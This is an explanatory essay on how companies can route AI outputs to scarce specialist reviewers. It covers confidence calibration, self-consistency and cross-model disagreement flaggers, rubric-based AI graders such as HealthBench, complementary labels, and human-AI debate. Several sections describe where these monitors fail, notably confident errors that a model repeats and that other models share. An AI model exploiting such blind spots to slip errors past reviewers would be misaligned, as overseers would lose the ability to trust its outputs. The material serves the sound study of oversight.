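The median is the middle record's wait, so it shows very little about the slowest half. If six records out of ten take four hours and the other four take a year, the median is four hours and the mean is 146 days. If the four slow ones took ten years instead, the median would still be four hours. A record that never reaches Research Grade has no waiting time to include, so the median can leave out the hardest cases.

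A backlog can therefore grow quickly while the median stays excellent. Callaghan and colleagues say that the amount of data on iNaturalist has grown by an average of 50% a year over the past decade. Suppose that a site's new records grow at that rate, while the number its identifiers can handle grows by 30% a year. They take the easy records first and finish them within a day:

| Year | New records | Named within a day | Added to the backlog | Total backlog |
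|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 117,000 | 33,000 | 43,000 |
| 3 | 225,000 | 152,100 | 72,900 | 115,900 |
| 4 | 337,500 | 197,730 | 139,770 | 255,670 |

Identifiers name more than half of the new records within a day in each of the four years, so the median wait never exceeds a day. Meanwhile, the backlog grows 25-fold, and all the records in it are difficult.

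The experiments give a rough idea of how many iNaturalist records are unfinished. In January 2024, the site had about 108 million Research Grade records. Across the first four experiments, 57% of the sampled records had that label, which implies that around 80 million others on the site didn't. Many of those aren't waiting for identification, because they show garden plants or pets, or lack a date or place. Others will never get a species name because the photo doesn't show enough detail.

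Users can vote to take such hopeless records out of the queue so that specialists don't keep looking at them. But in December 2025 iNaturalist found about 20,000 records that people had pushed into its lowest category by misusing this vote. Some had a precise identification and only needed a second person to confirm it.

Identifiers feel that they are falling behind. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a volunteer who sorts out disputed records of flowering plants from the Western Cape of South Africa described having 66 pages left and getting through one to three a day. The volunteer wrote that new specialists "trickle in" while the backlog grows, and that "we are not waving, we are drowning." Large public events add to the backlog because some people join for a single day, upload records that are hard to identify and never come back to answer questions.

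iNaturalist's first "ID-a-thon", a month-long drive that began in December 2025, aimed to bring in new identifiers, and it started them on records with no name at all. That sorting gets records to the right specialist sooner, but it can't increase the number of people who know the difference between two species of *Lucilia*, so their own pile may grow faster as a result.

A company with a queue of AI outputs for specialists could make the same misjudgement by tracking the median wait for a review. It would learn more from the share of outputs in each subject still unreviewed after a week, a month and a year. A subject with no reviewer would show up as 100% unreviewed, whereas a median based on finished reviews would leave it out.

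## Choosing which model outputs a specialist should see

iNaturalist can leave much of its sorting to volunteers who browse for records they like. Nobody will browse a million chatbot answers for fun, so a company needs software that makes two decisions about each output: whether a specialist should see it and, if so, which one.

### When it pays to ask

Research on "learning to defer" gives a rule for the first decision. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out an influential version. A model can either classify a case itself or hand it to an expert. It should hand the case over when:

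expected loss from the model's answer > expected loss from the expert's answer + cost of asking

Suppose that a wrong answer costs a company $100 and a specialist's review costs $20:

| Chance the model is wrong | Chance the specialist is wrong | Expected loss without review | Expected loss with review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $10 | $25 | Keep the model's answer |
| 30% | 5% | $30 | $25 | Ask the specialist |
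| 30% | 25% | $30 | $45 | Keep the model's answer |

The last row could be a photo of a moss that nobody can name without a microscope. The model and the specialist will probably both do badly on it. An older approach, which sends the specialist every case where the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, would waste the specialist's time here.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training a model as usual, then choosing between it and the expert by estimating which is more likely to be right, can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the expert is perfect on one large group of cases. A model trained on both that group and a smaller one does badly on both, when its training should have concentrated on the smaller group, which the expert doesn't cover.

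*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against training a model around its experts like this. The model would be worst at the cases it normally hands over, so the system would do badly whenever the experts were unavailable. The argument is stronger for a chatbot, because most of its users will never get a specialist's review. A company would do better to make the model as good as possible on every subject and build the flagger separately.

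### Several specialists with limited hours

If one specialist is better than everybody else, the simple rule sends that person everything. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, work out what to do when each person can take only a certain share of the cases. Suppose that two people are available to check answers about flies, and their accuracy is:

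| | *Lucilia* specialist | General entomologist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about blowflies | 98% | 70% |
| Answers about other flies | 90% | 85% |

The *Lucilia* specialist is more accurate than the entomologist on both blowflies and other flies, but doesn't have time to check them all. Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy is to subtract a fixed "shadow price" from each person's expected accuracy and give the case to whoever has the highest result. If the deduction is 10 percentage points for the specialist and zero for the entomologist, the specialist scores 88 to the entomologist's 70 on blowflies and 80 to the entomologist's 85 on other flies. The specialist therefore gets the blowflies, where their advantage is larger. The software can find the right deduction as it goes along, by raising it when someone has had more than their share of cases and lowering it when they have had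 less.

This method learns how accurate people are by seeing the right answer after each case. That is reasonable for predictions whose outcomes are soon known, but on a rare subject the specialist's verdict may be the only answer available. Most methods for several experts also assume that every expert has judged every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that collecting these judgements costs money too, and counts each question put to an expert during training against the budget. Alves and colleagues need only one expert's judgement per training case, because they train a single model on the whole team's past decisions.

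Alves and colleagues tested their system on alerts about possible financial fraud, with teams of nine analysts who each had a limited workload. The system cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The analysts were simulated because large datasets with judgements by several real experts are scarce. The result supports the method for assigning cases, but can't show how well the method would predict real specialists' mistakes.

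### Asking the model how sure it is

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model for its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. It graded these probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

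Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had web access and one minute per question. Newer models have since replaced all 15, but the worst model was one of Google's most recent at the time, so a newer model won't necessarily score well.

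In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The problem was worst when a model stated high confidence in an answer even though its word probabilities showed it was unsure. One of the models was the small Gemma-3-4B, so the figures don't carry over directly to frontier models.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in the role of an AI grader. Lail, who works at the AI company Composo, gave it descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict how 100 rolls of each would come out:

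| What the description gave away | Average error (0 is perfect, 2 is the maximum) | Stated confidence out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 91 |
| That the die was weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Roughly which way | 0.34 | 59 |
| Almost everything | 0.007 | 15 |

The model was most confident when it knew nothing. It then predicted that rolls would be spread evenly across the faces, as for an ordinary fair die. Sending the dice with the lowest stated confidence to an expert would have worked no better than choosing dice at random. A model that knows only the common species in a genus could make a similar mistake, confidently describing a common species when the user has found a rare one.

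### Asking the model again

The software can also run the same question through the model many times. If the answers vary, the model is probably guessing. This takes more computation, but it doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence.

Looking for disagreement among a model's answers to the same question detects some errors well and others badly. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had got wrong and asked each one 15 more times. They separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. They then measured how often a detector based on disagreement rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where a coin toss would score 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detector scored 88% on the errors that varied and 46% on the repeated ones. As models got larger, the varying errors became much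 rarer, but the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On the hardest part of GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

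A flagger that selected every question with less than 80% agreement among GPT-4.1's answers would have flagged 23% of the questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong on 52% of all questions. On 37% of all questions it was wrong but consistent, so the flagger would have missed those errors. It would have caught the errors on the remaining 15% of questions, which are about 29% of all errors. Flagging 23% of the questions at random would have caught 23% of the errors.

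GPT-4.1 is an old model, and nobody recorded exactly which versions the students used, although Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test with a known version. Part of the consistency also came from the order of the options, because the models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. Ding ran a rougher test on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. The same rule would have flagged 12% of the questions and caught about a quarter of the model's errors, roughly twice as many as expected by chance.

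Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, and this seems to make their remaining errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else about the model. Althoubi took pairs of wrong answers to the same question and counted how often they matched. On one set of maths problems, the larger Qwen3's wrong answers matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. Matches were more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions and both model sizes.

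Reasoning also made the model much more accurate. On average, the share of problems it got wrong in most of its attempts fell from 37% to 14%. A company would gladly accept harder-to-flag errors in exchange for having fewer of them, but its flagger's job would be harder on the errors that remained.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. Models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the analysis controlled for their benchmark scores.

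### Asking other models

A different model may not share the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the smaller Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time. They used this to build a detector that combines the first model's internal signals with those of a second model as it processes the first one's answer. On Llama 3.1 8B's repeated science errors, the detector scored 87%, up from 79% with the first model's signals alone.

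Ding's results are less encouraging. On the 15 shared questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as chance would predict. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' figure because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong and that offered just three wrong options, whereas Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right. Two models can therefore make mostly different errors and still share enough of them to be a problem.

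*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between models to decide what experts should look at. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, following an early draft of the experts' labelling rules. For cases on which the models strongly disagreed, experts then gave labels and reasons, which a language model used to rewrite the rules. Models that followed the new rules matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the rules that the experts had spent six months developing themselves.

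That is a good result for a few hours of expert time, although it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed cases and how much from having the experts explain their answers. The method also misses errors that all six models share. The disagreement score used by He and colleagues runs from 0, when all the models choose the same label, to 1, when they all choose different ones, so a wrong label chosen by all six scores 0, just as a right one would.

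A company could instead have a single AI grader mark each answer and flag the ones with low marks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave every answer a higher score than the examining committee did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee found. Its scores for style and language were close to the committee's. Current models would presumably do better, but on a rare subject the grader wouldn't have a correct analysis to compare answers with.

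### Rare subjects and implausible answers

Models do worse on rare subjects, so the software could flag outputs about them. It could measure rarity by how often a subject comes up, or by how closely an output resembles ones people have already checked.

Rarity by itself is a weak sign of error, because most answers on rare subjects may still be right. In the invented chatbot figures at the start, 11% of all answers were wrong, compared with 20% of those on rare subjects, so choosing only rare subjects would less than double the share of errors in a specialist's queue. It would also miss an answer that mistakes a rare species for a common one.

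Lail's work comes closest to testing this signal. It separates two reasons a grader might be unsure. Experts may disagree, in which case another opinion won't settle much, or the grader may not know what experts think, in which case another opinion helps a lot. Lail's method estimates the grader's ignorance partly from how familiar an item is.

In an experiment on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, sending people the 10% of pairs with the highest estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than sending them the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. But a much simpler rule, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far, did about as well. The grader was roughly equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the experiment couldn't really test familiarity, and according to Lail no public dataset could. Still, a company could easily copy the simpler rule by starting with the subjects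 that specialists have checked least.

Plausibility checks like eBird's filters test the content of the answer instead. Software could look up every reference, or flag a plant that an answer places on the wrong continent. Looking up references would have caught the invented worm papers that ChatGPT gave Davinack. However, someone has to write the rules for each subject, and many errors are plausible, such as attributing long hairs to the wrong species of *Thaspium*.

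### Combining the signals

The signals fail in different ways, so a flagger can do better by combining them. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this on content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They trained a second, simple model to predict when the first was wrong, using the probabilities the first model assigned to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear rule. The combination balanced accuracy and cost better than any existing measure they compared it with.

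To train a predictor like this, a company needs examples of the model's errors. In one of Bachar and colleagues' two datasets, the models were wrong on 10–20% of 1,500 posts, which gave the predictor 150 to 300 errors to learn from. If only one output in 1,000 contained an error, 1,500 outputs would contain one or two errors.

A predictor can also stop working when the model changes. Althoubi found that when the smaller Qwen3 assigned a high probability to the words of its answer, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A flagger trained on outputs with reasoning off would have sent specialists the wrong outputs once reasoning was on. A company would therefore have to retest its flagger on every new model, using new judgements from specialists.

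### Splitting preference judgements between people and AI

Companies can use the same idea for the choices between two answers that they use in training. AI can make most of these choices cheaply, which leaves people for the ones it is likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a way of finding them:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A second model learns to score answers from those picks.
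3. The software compares the scores in each pair. If GPT-4o's pick scores much higher than the other answer, the software trusts it. If it scores much lower, the software reverses the pick.
4. People judge pairs from the doubtful region in between.
5. The second model trains again, with the human choices counted several times over, and the process repeats.

On a well-known set of choices between chatbot replies, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 74.7% of the time. After people had judged 6% of the pairs, the second model agreed 89.6% of the time. On a set of summaries, human judgements on 7% of the items raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each targeted human judgement on the chatbot replies added about 16 times as much accuracy as a judgement on a randomly chosen pair.

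Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots on the results and had another AI model compare their answers with those of a standard model. The chatbot trained on the mixed choices won 58.1% of the comparisons, while one trained entirely on human choices won 55.7%. The mixed choices may have worked better because the method filtered out some careless human judgements.

These are strong results for ordinary preferences, but the test counted the human choice as right, so it can't detect errors that people also missed. The method also relies on errors clashing with the general pattern of GPT-4o's picks. If GPT-4o always prefers the same wrong claim about a genus of flies, the second model will learn that preference as part of the pattern, and the software will treat those picks as reliable.

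### A million outputs and 2,000 places

A made-up example shows what a flagger can achieve. Suppose a company has a million outputs, 1,000 of which contain an error that only a specialist would see. Its specialists have time to read 2,000 outputs, and they catch 90% of the errors in the outputs they read.

| How the company fills the 2,000 places | Errors among them | Errors found | Errors remaining |
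|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 2 | about 2 | about 998 |
| Flagger with 30% recall | 300 | 270 | 730 |
| The same flagger, with readers who catch everything | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Flagger with 40% recall | 400 | 360 | 640 |

Specialists find 150 times as many errors per review when they check flagged outputs as when they check a random sample. At $20 a review, each error found costs about $150 instead of about $22,000. But 730 errors, nearly three quarters of the total, remain, and 700 of them never reached a specialist. Raising the flagger's recall to 40% would find 90 more errors, whereas specialists who caught every error they were shown would find only 30 more.

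A recall of 30% is demanding for this flagger because it can select only one output in 500. The disagreement rule for GPT-4.1 had about the same recall but flagged nearly a quarter of the questions. When errors are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate is a problem. If the flagger caught 30% of the errors but also flagged 1% of the correct outputs, it would produce 9,990 false alarms along with the 300 errors. The specialists could read only a fifth of the flagged outputs and would find about 52 errors.

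### Measuring what the flagger missed

The company in the example wouldn't know that its recall was 30%. To calculate recall, it would need the total number of errors, but it would know only about the ones specialists found.

Specialists could audit a random sample of the outputs that the flagger passed over. The 998,000 unflagged outputs contain 700 errors, so a sample of 2,000 would contain about 1.4 errors on average, with a one in four chance of containing none. The audit would take as much specialist time as the whole review.

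Statisticians have a rule of thumb for such cases, the "rule of three". If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking how high the error rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean sample:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A clean audit of 2,000 outputs therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 0.15%, which allows for up to about 1,500 errors among the unflagged outputs. With 300 errors in the flagged pile, recall could be from 17% to 100%. The true range is slightly wider, because the auditors would miss some errors too. To show that recall was at least 90%, the company would need to audit about 90,000 unflagged outputs and find no errors, and that is 45 times as many outputs as its specialists can read.

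Planting known errors would be cheaper, but it could make a flagger look better than it is. If a specialist swaps two facts in a correct answer and the flagger asks the model the same question again, the model will probably give the original answer. The flagger can then catch the planted error because the two answers disagree, but it would miss a real error that the model repeats every time.

### Random samples within rare subjects

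All these methods are weakest when a model states a wrong fact confidently and gives it every time the software repeats the question, and other models make the same mistake. Most of the signals will then mark the answer as safe.

The remedy is to have specialists also check some unflagged outputs, sampled from within rare subjects rather than from all subjects together. Suppose the chatbot has given 10,000 unflagged answers about flies, and 100 of them are wrong. A random sample of 300 of these answers would contain about three errors on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A random sample of 300 from all the unflagged outputs would contain about 0.2 errors on average, and most such samples would contain none.

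If the company took those 300 places at random from the flagger's 2,000, its specialists would find about three new errors but miss about 40 flagged ones. They would miss fewer if the company dropped the outputs the flagger rated least likely to be wrong. Each new error is still worth more than a flagged one, because the flagger would never have found it. If all three new errors are mix-ups between the same two species, the company can search the other 9,700 answers for that mistake and use what it finds to train the flagger.

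A company couldn't do this separately for 100,000 subjects, so it would have to group related ones, take a few groups at a time and probably begin with those that specialists have checked least. It should also mix the sampled outputs with the flagged ones without marking which is which, because specialists may read an answer less carefully if they know the software didn't flag it.

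## Getting more supervision from each specialist judgement

A company's specialists can read only a few thousand outputs, however well it chooses them, so it may also want to learn more from each judgement. Specialists can often rule out a wrong answer even when they don't know the right one. If they know the right answer, they can also write down what a good answer must contain and have an AI grader do the marking. The company can also give non-specialists AI help, hoping they will judge more like specialists.

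### Ruling out one answer

Suppose a patient has a disease of the heart, lungs, liver or skin, and no available doctor knows all four fields. A cardiologist may still be able to say that it isn't a heart disease, a judgement researchers call a complementary label. The hoverfly verifier who receives the blowfly from the windowsill can also give one, by saying that it isn't a hoverfly.

Yin and colleagues worked out how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements. They use multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field:

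1. For each question, the software picks one of the specialists at random.
2. It asks whether the right answer is the option in that specialist's field, and nothing else.
3. A "yes" gives the full answer, while a "no" rules out one option.
4. After a "no", the software checks whether the model had chosen the option that the specialist ruled out.

A model that answered correctly can't have chosen the rejected option. A model that answered wrongly chose one of the K − 1 wrong options, where K is the number of options, so it has a one in K − 1 chance of having chosen the rejected one. Each error that comes to light therefore stands for K − 1 errors in total. If *q* is the share of rejected options that the model avoided, its accuracy *A* is:

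*A* = (K − 1)*q* − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has four options, and specialists have rejected one option in each of 1,000 questions. The model chose 50 of the rejected options, so *q* is 0.95 and *A* is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85. The company learns that about 150 of the model's answers are wrong, but it can identify only 50 of them.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the company needs more of them. If *n*_o full answers would give a certain precision, the number of "no" answers that gives the same precision is:

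*n*_c = (1 + (K − 2)/*A*) × *n*_o

| Options | Model's accuracy | "No" answers needed to match 100 full answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85% | 335 |
| 4 | 50% | 500 |
| 16 | 85% | 1,747 |
| 16 | 20% | 7,100 |

The last row is less bad than it looks, because one specialist in 16 will say "yes" and supply a full answer. Yin and colleagues give a formula for combining both kinds of answer, which reduces the questions needed per full answer from 71 to about 13. The company could instead put the same question to one specialist after another until somebody says "yes", which would take between eight and nine questions on average. With four options, the two approaches need about the same number of questions. Asking a single random specialist is therefore most useful when there are few fields, or when the other specialists are hard to reach.

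The formula is unreliable if specialists choose which option to reject. If they all rejected the most obviously wrong option, which no model would pick, *q* would be 1 and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

The formula also multiplies the specialists' own mistakes. If they wrongly rule out 5% of the answers that belong to their field, the estimate in the four-option example falls from 85% to about 81%. The damage is worse if the mistakes all concern one disease, because every model that recognises the disease then loses marks for it. A company that trained on these labels would teach its model to avoid the right answer.

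Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease and on Japanese companies' financial reports sorted into 16 industries. On the medical abstracts, full labels put a model's accuracy at 70.4%, complementary labels at 68.8%, and the two combined at 69.7%. On 496 financial reports, full labels gave 19.4% and complementary labels gave 10.8%, but the second estimate had a standard error of about 16 points, so it is useless by itself. On 3,269 reports, full labels gave 21.7% and complementary labels gave 26.6%, and the standard error fell to about six points. They also gave the labels to software that designs AI workflows by trial and error, and the resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on the medical abstracts and on science and maths questions.

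Yin and colleagues generated all the labels from answer keys instead of asking specialists, so their simulated specialists never made mistakes, hesitated or disagreed about where one field ended and another began. The tests show that the arithmetic works, but real cardiologists might give much messier labels.

The method also needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can be turned into a choice from a list, such as finding a software fault by asking each team whether the fault is in its component. This is harder for a question about how two wildflowers differ, because someone would first have to know enough about *Thaspium* to write the options.

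### Writing the marking scheme once

A rubric can deal with answers in free text. For the question about *Thaspium chapmanii* and *Thaspium barbinode*, the expert might write:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that *T. chapmanii* has the longer hairs | +5 |
| States that *T. chapmanii* grows in drier places | +3 |
| Claims that the two species have differently shaped leaves | −4 |

ChatGPT's original answer would get −4 out of a possible 8. An AI grader with no information about the genus could assign this score, because the criteria contain the facts. A criterion such as "describes the hairs correctly" would be much less useful, since the grader would need another source for the correct description.

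The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about 185 per physician. GPT-4.1 decides, one criterion at a time, whether each answer meets it. Every new model therefore gets at least 48,562 verdicts without further work from the physicians.

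When marking takes little effort, it is also practical to ask a model the same question many times and look at its worst answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that performance on HealthBench drops by a third in the worst case.

These verdicts are only useful if GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as a physician would. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and GPT-4.1.

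OpenAI measured the grader with a score called macro F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", the calculation is:

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict ÷ (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, far better than that but well short of a perfect 1.

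Matching another physician is a fairly low standard when physicians disagree this often. Whether it is good enough depends on why they disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that most of the variation in verdicts came from the particular case, and hardly any came from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. A company could therefore get more consistent verdicts by adding the missing details to its test cases.

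They also checked whether physicians disagreed less when grading within their own specialty, and found no effect. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so the test could easily have missed a real effect and is only weak evidence against recruiting specialists.

A bigger gap is that OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 on only 34 general criteria that many conversations share, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to mark 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were specific. It also rechecked GPT-4.1 and got 0.707, almost the same score as OpenAI, but it used the same 34 general criteria. GPT-4.1 might do better on the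 specific criteria because they are more concrete, or worse because they contain more specialist vocabulary.

Several newer medical benchmarks handle the grader more carefully. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics marked 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. The grader's passing standard was lenient, though. It passed if its macro F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, so a grader can pass more easily when there is less evidence about it. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared its grader with two physicians on only 50 cases.

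*ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, and uses two graders, GPT-5.1 and a small model that physicians supervised. An answer gets no credit unless it meets at least ten of the 30 criteria, so a model can't get a respectable score from many thin answers.

Another option is to limit what the AI grader has to judge. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which AI agents work with patients' electronic records. Ordinary software checks whether the agent left the record in the right state, and a grader with a rubric judges only the reasoning and documentation. The same paper describes HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 questions from clinicians that adjusts scores for answer length because length can influence an automated grader.

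Models now do very well on these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' answers on the original HealthBench, though GPT-4.1 was also the grader and so graded its own answers. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A rubric can still be useful once models outscore doctors, because several physicians working slowly on one question can include things that a single physician would forget to mention.

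There is less evidence about AI graders outside medicine, and GPT-4o's generous marking of the Polish legal exam is not encouraging. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark on which AI graders were about 27% more accurate with criteria written by experts than with criteria written by a model. That is a good reason to have specialists write the criteria, even if a model could write a plausible list faster.

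The main danger of rubrics is that one mistake affects every answer marked with them. Suppose the *Thaspium* expert accidentally swaps the two names in the first criterion. Every correct answer then loses five points, and every answer with the hairs the wrong way round gains five. If 100 people had instead marked the answers separately and one had mixed up the names, about 1% of the verdicts would be wrong. Marking more answers with the faulty rubric doesn't help, because the average settles on the wrong value. A model trained with the rubric would learn the mistake.

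A second specialist should therefore check the rubric before the grader uses it. The company could also look for criteria that all its best models fail, because some of these will be wrong rather than hard.

Even a perfect rubric only works for the question it was written for. That suits training and testing, where a company collects many answers to the same question, but most questions users ask about rare subjects are new. General criteria like HealthBench's 34 can be applied to new questions, but then the grader itself needs the specialist knowledge, which it probably lacks on a rare subject.

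### Helping people who aren't specialists

In open consultation, the simplest kind of AI help, a model gives its best answer with arguments for it, and the person decides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two methods meant to improve on this in *Confirmation bias*, and neither gave an overall advantage.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question a chatbot, which they knew was right most of the time. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options. People got 55% right on their own and 71% after using the chatbot. The chatbot's first answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them.

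Reading both arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a judge needs help. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Many of the people who overruled a wrong answer did so because they noticed the chatbot contradicting itself. This will probably work less well on newer models, which tend to repeat the same error.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4:

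| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and its list | 73% |
| Ten people with no AI help | 73% |

Two of the ten people without AI help did better than all 106 others. The list may have failed partly because it wasn't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

After doing research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any part of an answer made people trust the whole answer more.

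These results also cast doubt on the first sandwiching experiment, in which people chatting with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by using their own knowledge where they had it and accepting the model's answer otherwise. That strategy stops working once the model has all the knowledge they have.

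### Later results with AI help

Google DeepMind got a more positive result by giving people only the cases that the AI found difficult. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an AI rater to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers against the web. It rated each sentence 50 times. When no more than 62% of its usable ratings agreed, people judged the sentence instead:

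| Who judged | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations to help the people | 91.3% |

Seeing only the evidence helped people when the AI rater was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. As people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and by then the more leading kinds of help made them worse at it. Specialists are presumably more like the practised raters than the beginners, so a company shouldn't assume that its specialists would benefit from any of this help.

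Even the best arrangement misjudged about 167 sentences. The AI rater was confidently wrong about around 125 of these, so no person saw them.

The approach hasn't worked as well on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions that included graduate-level science, long documents and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination was right 69.3% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so passing exactly those questions to people could have raised accuracy to almost 78%. The model's confidence gave too little indication of which questions those were.

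People then saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the help made no significant difference, which is disappointing if the purpose is to catch its errors.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic.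 When a single adviser argued for one side, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The best results came from combining the votes of several people who had each read the debate, weighted by their confidence, which raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

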